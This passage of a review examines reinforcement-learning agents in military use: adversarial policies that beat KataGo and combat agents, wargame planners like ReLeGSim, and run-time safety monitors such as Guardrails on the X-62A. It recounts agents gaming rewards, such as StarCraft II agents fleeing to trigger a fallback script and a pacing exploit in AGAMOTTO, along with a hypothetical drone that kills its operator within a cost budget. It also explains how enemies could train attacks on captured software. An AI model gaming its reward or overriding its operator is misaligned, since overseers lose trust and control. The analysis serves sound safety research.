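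The table shows how often the new adversaries won. The last column gives their training computation as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
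| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure makes the defense look stronger than it was, because the transformer had trained only briefly and most of the adversary's total compute came from the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took fewer GPU-days than training the transformer had.

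The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. But each defended program still lost to some variant of the same attack. These variants look almost alike to a human, and a player who can stop one can stop them all. KataGo learned from thousands of examples, but what it learned did not transfer nearly as well from one variant to another.

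Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays its equal has little reason to explore such positions. Deep learning more generally could also be at fault. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, which would require more efficient ways of finding them, or using methods that aim directly at an equilibrium. One such method has worked in Stratego, a board game that is more like combat than Go is because players cannot see which pieces they are facing.

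Nothing published since seems to have fixed this weakness in Go programs. A hybrid of the two network types resisted cyclic positions better but remained vulnerable, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial policies as a known way to exploit KataGo. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said in a live stream that people could beat the top programs by playing deliberately messy, stupid-looking moves, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than recorded games, but it fits the earlier results.

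*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for language models, where training attackers and defenders together made the defenders more robust to attacks kept out of training. This supports the idea that training against a broad enough range of attacks can help, although robustness to a held-out set is a lower standard than robustness to an attacker who trains against the finished model.

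### Evidence from simulated combat

Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so tests in other settings matter. *FightLadder* (2024) used the video game Street Fighter, where, as in a dogfight, both sides act at the same time and have to react quickly. Even agents trained in a league lost about 94% of fights to new opponents trained to exploit them. People could also beat some agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

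The closest military parallel is in cyber defence. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had tested RL agents that defend computer networks almost entirely against attackers that followed fixed scripts. In simulated networks, those agents did far worse against attackers that learned from earlier attempts. High scores against scripted attackers were therefore a poor guide to how the agents would cope with an opponent that adapts.

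The nearest evidence for air combat is *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), which tested a simulated drone against eight scripted opponents it had not met in training. The drone came out ahead against all of them, but its performance dropped sharply against some. None of these opponents had learned to beat it, so the test shows that the drone is sensitive to unfamiliar tactics, but not how badly it could do against an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

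*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) covers a different threat, in which an attacker corrupts the data a simulated commander receives. An enemy needs access to a sensor or data link to do this, but can carry out an adversarial policy just by moving in view of the agent.

The opponent may not need to be a combatant. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained third parties to disrupt agents without fighting them. Retraining the victims did not produce a stable policy and worsened their normal performance. An existing defence worked with one attacker and one victim in a zero-sum game, but few battles take that form.

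### What an enemy would need

The attackers in these studies had a great advantage over a real enemy because they could practise against the victim as often as they liked. At ten decisions a second, Gleave's 20 million time steps would take 23 days of nonstop fighting, which is more practice than any air force could get in combat.

An enemy could train against a military system by capturing a copy of it. Small attack drones regularly come down in enemy territory, and if engineers can run the software from one of them, they can train an opponent against it in a simulator day and night. They don't need to understand the network, since Gleave and colleagues used only the victim's actions. Encryption and self-erasing memory would make this harder. Cheap drones are the most exposed, because a fighter aircraft is less likely to be captured in a usable state.

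Another possibility is to record many encounters and train an imitation on them. But recordings mostly show ordinary fights, while an adversarial policy exploits situations that rarely occur. A copy of the runner trained on games against standing blockers might respond quite differently from the original to a blocker on the ground.

But an enemy may not need an accurate copy. The cyclic attack worked against several Go programs that different teams had built with similar methods. An air force could train its own agents by self-play, look for tricks that beat them, and then try those tricks on the enemy's agents. The Go results suggest that people should take part in this work, because the adversarial program rarely beat programs it had not trained against, while a human who understood the attack could adapt it to each opponent and usually won.

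In Go, however, an attacker can try a trick repeatedly without physical losses. At the 6.1% success rate against Leela Zero, an attacker would lose about 15 games for every win. An air force could not sustain that ratio with crewed fighters, but it might with very cheap drones. A sequence that depends on exact positions may also fail in real flight, where wind and sensor errors disturb it. But Gleave and colleagues found that programs with more inputs were easier to attack, and a combat aircraft has many sensors for an opponent to influence.

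Defenders can make the enemy's task harder by varying their policies. Suppose a trick beats agent A in 90% of fights and agent B in 5%. If half the fleet runs A, half runs B, and the enemy can't tell which is which, the trick works 47.5% of the time. The benefit depends on the two agents having different weaknesses, and the transformer-based Go program shows that changing the type of network does not guarantee this. If the trick beat B in 78% of fights instead of 5%, it would work 84% of the time.

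### Human pilots are exploitable too

Human pilots also have habits an enemy can exploit. Banger, the F-16 pilot who lost to Falco, said training rules had given him some. All pilots also share physical limits that training can't remove, such as how long they can endure a 9 g turn. An agent with a hidden weakness might still lose fewer aircraft than the pilots it replaces.

The fair comparison is therefore how easily an enemy can find a weakness and how long that weakness lasts. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for this called "human robustness", which an agent fails if an ordinary skilled person, taking over at the right moment without hindsight, would consistently have done much better. KataGo clearly fails, since even an amateur can stop the cyclic attack almost every time. By contrast, nobody has shown that another pilot in Banger's seat would have beaten Falco.

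People can also change their approach between encounters. Shin lost his first game against KataGo badly, then chose an opening that left less of the board to fight over and won the second, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes. Adapting does not always work, as Banger found in his last fight, but it forces an enemy to keep finding new tricks, whereas a frozen agent repeats its mistake. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the agent while attackers are still probing it, but a weapon that used them would run an untested policy.

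Developers can retrain an agent once they know about a weakness, and in the nine-round arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Retraining helps less if they discover the weakness only by losing a battle. Unlike pilots, who differ from one another, aircraft with the same policy all have the same weakness. An enemy who found it could keep it secret until it mattered, then use it against all of them at once.

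## Wargame agents that command whole units

Researchers exposed KataGo's weakness by training an agent against one fixed opponent, and planners can use the same method to look for weaknesses in a military plan. Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces have developed a simulator called ReLeGSim for this kind of work. Its agents command a battalion, usually several hundred soldiers divided into companies. They decide where each company goes and when to call for artillery.

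### What a ReLeGSim agent sees and does

ReLeGSim is a turn-based game played on a map built from real elevation data and satellite images. The attacker has to capture a target area before time runs out, and the defender has to hold it until then. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with up to ten companies a side, normally eight tank companies and two reconnaissance companies. The agent received the terrain as a 64-by-64-pixel image, along with tables of its own companies, the enemy's companies and the available fire support. Its network included a memory because the agent could not observe everything.

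That agent wrote its orders as short sentences, using a vocabulary of 22 words and symbols. Many possible sentences were useless, such as an order to a company that the enemy had already destroyed. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sentences with a menu. The agent picks a company, then an action (do nothing, move, take up a defensive position, observe or request fire support), then a detail such as the destination. The software hides options that are impossible at that moment, a technique called action masking.

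Under the basic reward, the agent gained a little for each step towards the target and lost a little for each step away from it. Capturing the target in time earned a large bonus, which grew with the number of surviving companies.

To test an operations plan, a user draws attack arrows on the map and marks each attack as main, supporting or suppressing. The agent must then carry out that plan, even if it could find a better one. The developers first tried rewarding the agent for staying near the planned route. Their reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code with conflicting goals, and the agent still departed from the plan when that raised its score.

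Suppose the planned route succeeds 50% of the time and a detour through a wood succeeds 80% of the time. If the penalty for leaving the route is too small, the agent takes the detour, and the planners see an 80% success rate for the plan instead of 50%.

The developers solved this by extending the masks to hide every action that departs from the plan, which let them return to a simple reward. However, masks can make a plan look worse than it is, because a masked agent that runs into an ambush can't leave the route, as a real commander might.

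### Looking for weak points in a plan

In the 2025 study, the agent first learned to capture the target without a plan. Heatmaps of its movements showed which approaches it used most and where fighting broke out, and the researchers used these maps to write plans that might work. Training went through 14 levels of difficulty, from one attacker with no enemy to seven units a side, and took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors.

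Möbius and colleagues compared three plans by running each many times from varied starting conditions and recording the success rate, losses and duration. They concluded that the method can find vulnerabilities. If most losses occurred at one river crossing, for example, planners would know to examine that part of the plan.

Their evidence shows only that the process works from start to finish. Their discussion of the results doesn't name any flaw that the agents found in the three plans, or compare the agents' findings with those of experienced officers. They leave whether the agent can handle unfamiliar scenarios to future research, and they present it as an aid to commanders, not a replacement.

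It is also unclear which side was learning. The introduction describes agents that learn to fight an opponent who strictly follows the plan, but the description of the method applies the masks to the learning agent. Training an agent to carry out the plan as well as possible measures how good the plan can be, whereas training an agent that is free to oppose the plan searches for the enemy move that wrecks it, which is closer to what a planner fears.

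### Why one network struggles as the battle grows

*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a Marine Corps officer's dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, measures how learned agents cope with larger battles. Black used Atlatl, a wargame that is played on a board of hexagons and scores kills, losses and control of cities. Larger boards also had more units, up to 12 per side on the largest.

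Ten units can be arranged on a 5×5 board in about 10¹³ ways, and 24 units on a 12×12 board in about 10⁵¹. A network can generalise from similar arrangements, but Black gave each agent ten million training steps whatever the size of the board, so agents on larger boards experienced a smaller share of the possible arrangements.

One agent observed the whole board, while another had a local view, with full detail for the hexagons near the unit it was moving and a rough summary of everything farther away. The table gives average scores over 100,000 games against a hand-written script. The script's score against itself is the benchmark.

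| Board | Whole-board view | Local view | Script | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 32 | 181 | 50 | −340 |
| 5×5 | −489 | 225 | 124 | −629 |
| 6×6 | −654 | 88 | 125 | −724 |
| 8×8 | −886 | −395 | 131 | −948 |
| 12×12 | −1,307 | −909 | 129 | −1,365 |

The agent with the whole-board view never beat the script, and on the largest board it did little better than random moves. The local view helped even on the smallest board, where it left out almost nothing. Black suggests that this is because the moving unit is always at the centre of the view, so what the agent learns in one part of the board applies everywhere. But the script still did better than the local-view agent on boards of 6×6 and larger.

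### Dividing the task between levels

Armies deal with size by dividing command into levels, and Black tried the same approach. In the first version, a learned "manager" chose an area of the board for a group of three units, and scripts controlled their movement and fighting. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), a separate paper on this design, explains that the manager makes a new decision only when all its surviving units have arrived. It therefore makes far fewer decisions than an agent that moves every unit on every turn, and each decision is easier to connect with its result.

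On a 10×10 board, this combination averaged 490 points, while the script averaged −1 and an RL agent that moved each unit itself averaged −603. However, each manager was trained and tested on the same ten starting positions, so it may have partly memorised them. Across five such sets, the combination's average ranged from 13 to 692. Black failed to train a manager that beat the script when every game started from a new position.

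The full hierarchy added a commander above the managers and played on a 20×20 board, with 9 to 27 units per side and new positions each game. At each level, software could choose among several scripts and learned policies by predicting which would score highest ("mixed" in the table).

| Commander | Managers | Units | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Standard script | 94 |
| Script | Script | City-seizing script | −9 |
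| Script | Script | Standard script | −152 |
| Script | Mixed | Standard script | −278 |
| Script | Mixed | Mixed | −916 |
| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | −949 |
| Learned | Learned | Learned | −1,670 |

These results did not support the hierarchy, and the best three-level version contained no learning. The lowest level did much of the damage, since returning the units to their standard script raised the score from −916 to −278. The upper levels also did harm, because the same script scored 94 without their direction.

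Black offers several possible explanations. A poor order from the commander may put the lower levels in situations their training did not cover. Black had also tuned the parts separately and never retuned them together, and the managers now chose among nine areas instead of 49. All of this changed at once, along with the board size, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The ReLeGSim team abandoned a strict hierarchy for a related reason. Its lower-level units struggled to balance obeying orders with responding to nearby enemies. The Swiss air-combat agents did much better with two levels, but their opponents had no commander. Hierarchies may still work for ground combat, but neither ground-combat project has shown that they do.

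### Why command is harder than piloting

Victory is hard to express as a single number. Suppose one plan captures a town 80% of the time and loses four companies on average, while another captures it 60% of the time and loses one. If a capture earns 10 points and each lost company subtracts 0.5, the first plan scores higher on average, 6 points to 5.5. If each lost company subtracts 1, the second scores higher, 5 to 4. Training cannot determine which penalty is right, because that depends on what the town is worth and what the battalion has to do next week. The 2023 version of ReLeGSim let the user choose between priorities such as attacking quickly and keeping losses low, which at least leaves this decision to the commander.

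Combat models are also crude, and agents can exploit the gaps in them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from 2019 in which researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the combat area, which triggered a fallback script, so they didn't have to learn to fight. Because the rewards rose and training seemed to be going well, a planner who looked only at the win rate would have missed the problem.

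A commander makes few decisions, and each has large consequences. Black's simulated commander had a turn only every 40 phases in an 80-phase game. A commander who sends the reserve to the wrong flank may not get it back in time, whereas a dogfighting agent that turns slightly the wrong way can correct itself a fraction of a second later.

A wargame simulator cannot be checked with anything like a flight test. The team that built the racing drone Swift corrected its simulator with about 50 seconds of recorded flight. An army can use exercises to check how fast its companies move or how far its radios reach, but no one in an exercise is under real fire, so estimates of casualties and panic remain guesses. Past battles provide some evidence, but each happened only once, often with weapons that armies no longer use.

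### What RAND found

The research organisation RAND published two relevant studies in 2024. In one of them, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues examined "broad" uses, in which a long and complex process leads to a few important decisions by a commander. They compared the technical risks, and the difficulty of bringing such systems into the armed forces, with the remedies in the published literature. They found many remedies that deal with one problem at a time, but none that deals with all the problems a broad military system would probably face.

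They found that the demand for training data grows with the size of the task and may exceed what the Pentagon can supply. They also found that trust may limit RL to processes that people already carry out, because people can't reasonably evaluate the output of larger ones. They recommend starting with small, narrow problems.

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning (RL) on planning a route for a group of aircraft through enemy air defences. It used RAND's simulation software to compare RL with conventional optimisation, which searches for the best answer to a precisely stated problem. RL typically did worse, but it could respond to change, whereas an optimised route is meant for a fixed set of threats.

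An aircraft flying eight miles a minute travels 40 miles in the five minutes planners might need to route it around a new missile site, and it may enter the missile's range. A trained policy can suggest a route almost at once, though a worse one than the planners would find. Scholl and colleagues therefore recommend RL for quickly rerouting uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing its plans and using the time gained to prepare better ones.

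*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an earlier RAND study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, warned that the choice of reward can change an agent's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly. Scholl and colleagues add that developers who know little about mission planning may not recognise bad behaviour, and so can't write a suitable reward.

### Newer work

Later research mostly confirms these limits. The most direct test is AGAMOTTO, a US Army prototype that trains a new agent for each mission, using the actual terrain and the expected enemy (Corbett, 2026, *AGAMOTTO*). It has to produce a plan within six hours on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. The first scenario involves two squads of about ten soldiers in a mock village. Even in this small scenario, Corbett concludes that RL alone takes too long, but considers adding imitation learning promising. The simulator also leaves out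 reconnaissance and drones, both of which a real squad might use.

The published rewards may let the squad gain points by pacing back and forth instead of fighting. The squad earns 0.002 for a decision that brings it closer to the enemy and loses only 0.0008 for one that takes it farther away, so each pair of moves forward and back gains 0.0012. With one decision per step and no discounting, pacing for a 5,000-step episode would earn 3 points.

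Destroying the enemy squad while losing five soldiers earns 7 points, and being wiped out after killing five enemies loses 7.75. With these rewards, fighting earns more on average than pacing only if the chance of victory is above about 73%. Corbett also mentions a small penalty for every step, which is not in the list of rewards. A penalty above 0.0006 would remove the gain from pacing, and so would a potential-based bonus.

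A plan with a high average score may still break a commander's limits. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews earlier RL planners and finds none that both states such limits as constraints and tests on new scenarios how often its plans violate them. Suppose a commander requires that at least 95% of missions lose no more than one aircraft. If a planner stays within the one-aircraft limit in all 59 of 59 new simulated missions, we can be about 95% confident that it meets the requirement, but only if the simulator models the enemy correctly.

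Much of the practical work has moved to language models. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events for several years, and that its effect on human judgement is still unexplored. Language models can draft a plan quickly without training on each scenario, which avoids AGAMOTTO's main difficulty. They do not show whether the plan would work, so agents that test plans in a simulator are still useful.

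### Advising and deciding

Suppose ReLeGSim's map wrongly labels a marsh as open ground, and an agent wins by driving tanks across it. If that agent commanded real tanks, it could send them into the marsh, where they would sink. When the agent is only testing a plan, an officer who knows the area can spot the mistake on the heatmap, discard the finding and correct the map. Finding such mistakes has some value in itself, and Möbius and colleagues report that watching their agents exposed weaknesses in the simulation.

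Using wargame agents to test a plan is useful only when they find a flaw, which an officer can then check. Finding no flaw does not show that the plan is sound. For example, if the simulator has no drones, the agents cannot discover that the plan fails against drones.

Asking an agent for the best plan is riskier than asking it to find flaws in one, even if a person makes the final decision. Suppose it compares 100 plans that would each succeed half of the time, and the simulator's estimates are typically 10 percentage points too high or too low. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 75% of the time because the simulator overestimates it the most. Comparing more plans increases the overestimate. Staff would have to check the whole plan to find the error, whereas a reported flaw gives them one place to check.

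Human review also needs time and knowledge. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that faulty advice can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* urges commanders to balance enthusiasm for such tools with an understanding of their limits. If AGAMOTTO used all six of its hours for training, the squad leader would have no time to question the result.

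The quick route changes that RAND recommends are the hardest to check, because their value lies in speed. In a few seconds, an operator can see whether a new route avoids the known missile sites, but not whether the agent has misjudged the range of a site that has just appeared. Scholl and colleagues limit the method to uncrewed aircraft, so such a mistake would mean losing an aircraft but no crew.

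## Run-time assurance: software that overrides unsafe commands

An operator can't check every command from an agent that issues ten a second, but a separate monitoring program can. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The monitor predicts the result of each command and changes the command if that result would break a safety limit. It can do this without information about how the agent chose the command, which helps when the agent is a neural network that nobody can read line by line.

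Fighters already use a simple form of run-time assurance. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Taking over this way suits an emergency, but not an aircraft that has to fly close to its limits for minutes at a time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a gentler system, called Guardrails, that its developers and the Air Force Test Pilot School flew on the X-62A in September 2024.

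### From a safety limit to a safe set

Guardrails starts with a safety function, h(x), where x is the aircraft's state: its position, attitude, roll rate and so on. The function is positive or zero when the aircraft is within a limit and negative when it is outside. For an altitude floor, it is just the height above the floor:

h(x) = H − H_min

If there are several limits, the system uses the smallest of their values, so a positive result means the aircraft is within all of them.

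An aircraft can be above the floor and still be unsafe. Suppose the floor is at 18,700 feet, as it was in the tests, and an aircraft at 19,700 feet is descending at 400 feet per second, so its h is 1,000. If the hardest pull-up available reduces the rate of descent by 64 feet per second every second, about twice the acceleration of gravity, stopping the descent takes 6.25 seconds and uses up 400² / (2 × 64) = 1,250 feet. The aircraft will therefore drop at least 250 feet below the floor, whatever command it receives.

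The useful safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states above the floor, because it contains only those from which the aircraft can still avoid dropping below the floor. Engineers call such a set "invariant", meaning that an aircraft that starts inside it can stay there indefinitely. In this example, an aircraft descending at v feet per second is in the safe set if it is at least v²/128 feet above the floor.

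Real aircraft are too complicated for a formula this short, so Guardrails finds the safe set by prediction. It has a backup manoeuvre, a fixed way of flying out of trouble, and it repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began that manoeuvre now. The result is a margin:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(x_T), smallest h(x_θ) for θ between 0 and T }

Here x_θ is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and T is how far ahead the prediction runs. The first term, h_b, checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can hold, such as level flight away from the boundary. The second term is the closest the aircraft would come to breaking a limit on the way there. If the margin is zero or more, the backup still works.

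The margin determines how much of the pilot's command gets through:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β h_I), or 1 if the margin is zero or less

At λ = 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, and at λ = 1 the backup command replaces it. The constant β sets how early the system starts to intervene. The table continues the example with β = 0.002 per foot. The pilot commands 1 g, which keeps the descent steady, and the backup commands 3 g.

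| Height above floor (ft) | Margin (ft) | λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,250 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 1.04 g |
| 2,000 | 750 | 0.22 | 1.45 g |
| 1,350 | 100 | 0.82 | 2.64 g |
| 1,250 | 0 | 1 | 3 g |

Each row assumes that the aircraft is still descending at 400 feet per second, but the early, partial pull-up slows the descent, so the margin shrinks more slowly and the pilot usually keeps some control. If the margin reaches zero, the backup takes full control and, by definition, keeps the aircraft inside the safe set. The Guardrails team proves that, under its model of the aircraft, no sequence of pilot commands can break the limits. The proof doesn't depend on who or what issues the commands, so it would also cover an RL agent.

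The backup maneuver on the X-62A was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. Staying level keeps the jet within its altitude limits, and turning around keeps it inside the geofence. At 700 feet per second and a 60-degree bank, the turn's radius is about 8,800 feet, so a jet heading straight for the fence would have to begin turning about 1.5 nautical miles away. A 75-degree bank cuts the radius to about 4,100 feet, but holding altitude then requires 3.9 g.

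### Control barrier functions

Guardrails belongs to a family of methods based on control barrier functions. The usual version limits how fast an aircraft may approach a boundary:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 200 feet per second, and one 500 feet above it at up to 50. The permitted speed falls to zero as the distance does, so the aircraft can approach the floor but never cross it. A function h is a control barrier function if there is always a command that satisfies this condition. A filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the pilot or agent issued.

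But real controls have limits. With α = 1, an aircraft 400 feet above the floor could descend at 400 feet per second, but to keep satisfying the condition it would have to slow its descent at more than 12 times the acceleration of gravity, which no F-16 can do. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that simply capping the filter's commands at what the aircraft can deliver removes the formal guarantee.

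Guardrails avoids this problem because its margin comes from a manoeuvre that already stays within the control limits. Blending also takes less computation than searching for the closest safe command, because it needs only the predicted margin, not how that margin changes with each of the eight quantities in the aircraft model. However, blending can alter a command that was already safe, as in the second row of the table.

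### The flights over Edwards

A human pilot flew all of the Guardrails tests, with no RL agent involved. The tests covered fourteen test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilot was repeatedly told to try to break the limits.

In the g-limit test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick while Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. To keep the design simple, the team had capped the command instead of predicting the load, and the jet's response was more complicated than the model's.

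The altitude test set a ceiling of 22,700 feet as well as the floor. The pilot pushed against each in turn, and the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had partial control. But the aircraft bounced gently up and down near the limits. When the pilot pushed towards the floor, λ rose and the backup countered the push. As the aircraft moved away, λ fell and the pilot's push had more effect again.

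To test the geofence, the pilot flew straight at its boundary. Guardrails gradually banked the jet until it was flying alongside the boundary, then for about 25 seconds cancelled most of the pilot's attempts to roll towards it. The last tests combined the geofence, the floor and the g-limit. In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. In another, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, where a level turn requires almost the full 4 g allowed.

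The team counts all fourteen points as successes but reports weaknesses. Guardrails began to intervene farther from the floor than it needed to. A stronger takeover near the boundary would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests limiting its pitch and angle of attack. The loss of speed also affects the accuracy of the prediction, because a slower aircraft can't pull as hard and the model did not track changes in airspeed. The model also treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind.

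The flights also did not test collision avoidance. Molnar and colleagues had combined it with geofencing, but only in simulation, and the Guardrails team leaves it to future work. This is a large gap for a dogfighting agent because the other aircraft is the most immediate hazard.

A hostile human pilot is a good test of whether the limits hold, but a worse test of how an RL agent would cope, because the pilot knew the software was there and could adapt to it. If an agent were trained without the monitor, its commands would no longer have their usual effects once the monitor was added. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, warns that a filter's corrections can push a policy away from the behaviour it learned. One answer is to train the agent with the monitor in place, though RL also has its own way of including safety limits.

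### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a budget d to the ordinary problem. The agent has to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c ] ≤ d

One common method scores unsafe behavior, subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward, and raises the multiple whenever the average score exceeds a set limit. Designers then don't have to guess the right multiple in advance.

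The weakness is the expectation, E, because the budget limits only the average cost. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story earns 50 points if it obeys its operator and 100 if it kills the operator. Suppose killing the operator has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01 and there is no discounting. The best policy that meets the constraint uses the whole budget, obeying in 99 flights out of 100 and killing the operator in the other, for an average of 50.5 points.

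The alternative is to require that the agent never enters a forbidden state:

Pr[ no failure at any time ] = 1

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the extreme case in which the budget is zero. A monitor that checks every command can guarantee zero cost if its safe set is correct, but a method that only estimates the average cost from sample flights can't, because a failure that happens once in a million flights will probably not appear in the sample.

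An average also depends on the enemy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, note that a policy may stay within its budget against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against a new one. If the training opponents rarely dive, an agent will rarely have to chase one towards the ground, but it could have to do so regularly against an enemy who always dives.

### Learning to lean on the monitor

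*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) provides the most systematic evidence on training with a monitor. Nathaniel Hamilton, then at Vanderbilt University, is not the colonel of the same surname. The team used PPO or soft actor-critic to train 880 agents on three simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft's speed limit depended on its distance from the target. The team trained agents ten times in each setting, with different random numbers, because a single run can do well by luck.

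The researchers compared five ways of training an agent. Two had no monitor, and one of those penalised the agent for breaking the safety limits. Of the three with a monitor, one had no penalty, one penalised the agent each time the monitor intervened, and one recorded the monitor's correction as though the agent had chosen it.

They also compared four monitor designs. An "explicit" monitor uses a formula for the safe set that is worked out in advance, while an "implicit" one predicts the system's path under a backup, as Guardrails does. Either kind can intervene in two ways. A "simplex" monitor switches entirely to the backup at the last moment, while an "active set-invariance filter" makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe.

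To find out whether agents had come to depend on the monitor, the researchers tested them with and without it. The table shows how often PPO agents trained with an implicit simplex monitor completed the task.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
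| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes became dependent on the monitor in one run but not in another run of the same set-up. Deducting points each time the monitor intervened made dependence less likely, because an agent could then score higher by avoiding unsafe actions itself.

A high success rate can hide an agent's dependence on the monitor, though. In the 2D task, agents trained with an explicit simplex monitor and no penalty still docked 83% of the time after the researchers removed the monitor, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of an average of 230 steps per flight. They had in effect relied on the monitor to brake. Agents trained with the penalty docked 89% of the time and broke a limit on only about one step per flight.

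Recording the monitor's correction as the agent's own choice worked badly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Agents trained this way kept a pendulum up for all 200 steps with the monitor on, but for only 65 on average without it.

Of the monitors, explicit simplex ones helped most in training. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because a monitor that intervenes only at the last moment lets the agent explore more. PPO gained more from the monitor than soft actor-critic did, but the comparison is weak because the docking rewards suited PPO, and soft actor-critic hardly ever docked in two dimensions. The best method overall was to train without a monitor and penalise violations, but the agent then breaks the limits while it learns, which does no harm in a simulator but could destroy a real aircraft.

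### Why later studies favour the filter

Work since 2024 looks much more favourable to training through a filter, partly because most researchers now assume that the filter will stay in place after training. Hamilton and colleagues, by contrast, judged a training method mainly by how well its agents performed after the filter was removed.

If the filter will stay in place after training, there is a good theoretical case for training with it. Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which blocks every command that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set and changes nothing else. Such a filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so the agent can still use them, and it corrects every other policy to make it safe. The best long-run result with the filter therefore equals the best result of any safe policy, provided the agent keeps the same filter after training.

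Their experiments used a simulated car. A filter that predicted the car's path if a backup took control allowed no violations in ten training runs, and the agents scored at least as well as those trained with two standard methods. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, let some violations through. The first filter was easy to build because a stopped car is safe. A jet can't stop in flight, so Guardrails needs a turn instead of a stop.

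In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained agents to fly a small quadcopter along a figure-eight slightly larger than its permitted area. In tests on the real drone with the filter on, an agent trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, and one trained without it scored 264. But an agent trained without the filter and penalised for violations scored 312, so most of the improvement did not require training with the filter.

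Their simulations also show how heavily an agent can depend on the filter. With a small penalty for corrections, the agent scored 214 out of 250 with the filter and 31 without it. With a penalty ten times larger, it scored 211 either way, though it still broke the limits without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard dependence as a problem if the filter is always on. That is reasonable for a laboratory drone, but a combat aircraft may lose the sensor or computer that its monitor needs. An agent that has never learned to brake would then be more dangerous than one trained without the filter.

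An agent trained with a safety filter doesn't have to depend on it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with both a filter and a reward for respecting the safety boundary, then removed the filter. The real robot still avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They wanted to remove the filter partly because sensor noise and limited computing power make filters hard to run on a humanoid. For a weapon, it seems safest to train the agent to act safely without the filter but still keep the filter in use.

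Wu and colleagues tested filters in a contest where two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, agents that used the same filter in training and deployment won more often than agents built with eight other safety methods and were the hardest to exploit. However, the researchers measured exploitability with the strongest opponent already in their tournament instead of training a new opponent against each finished agent, which is how researchers found KataGo's weaknesses.

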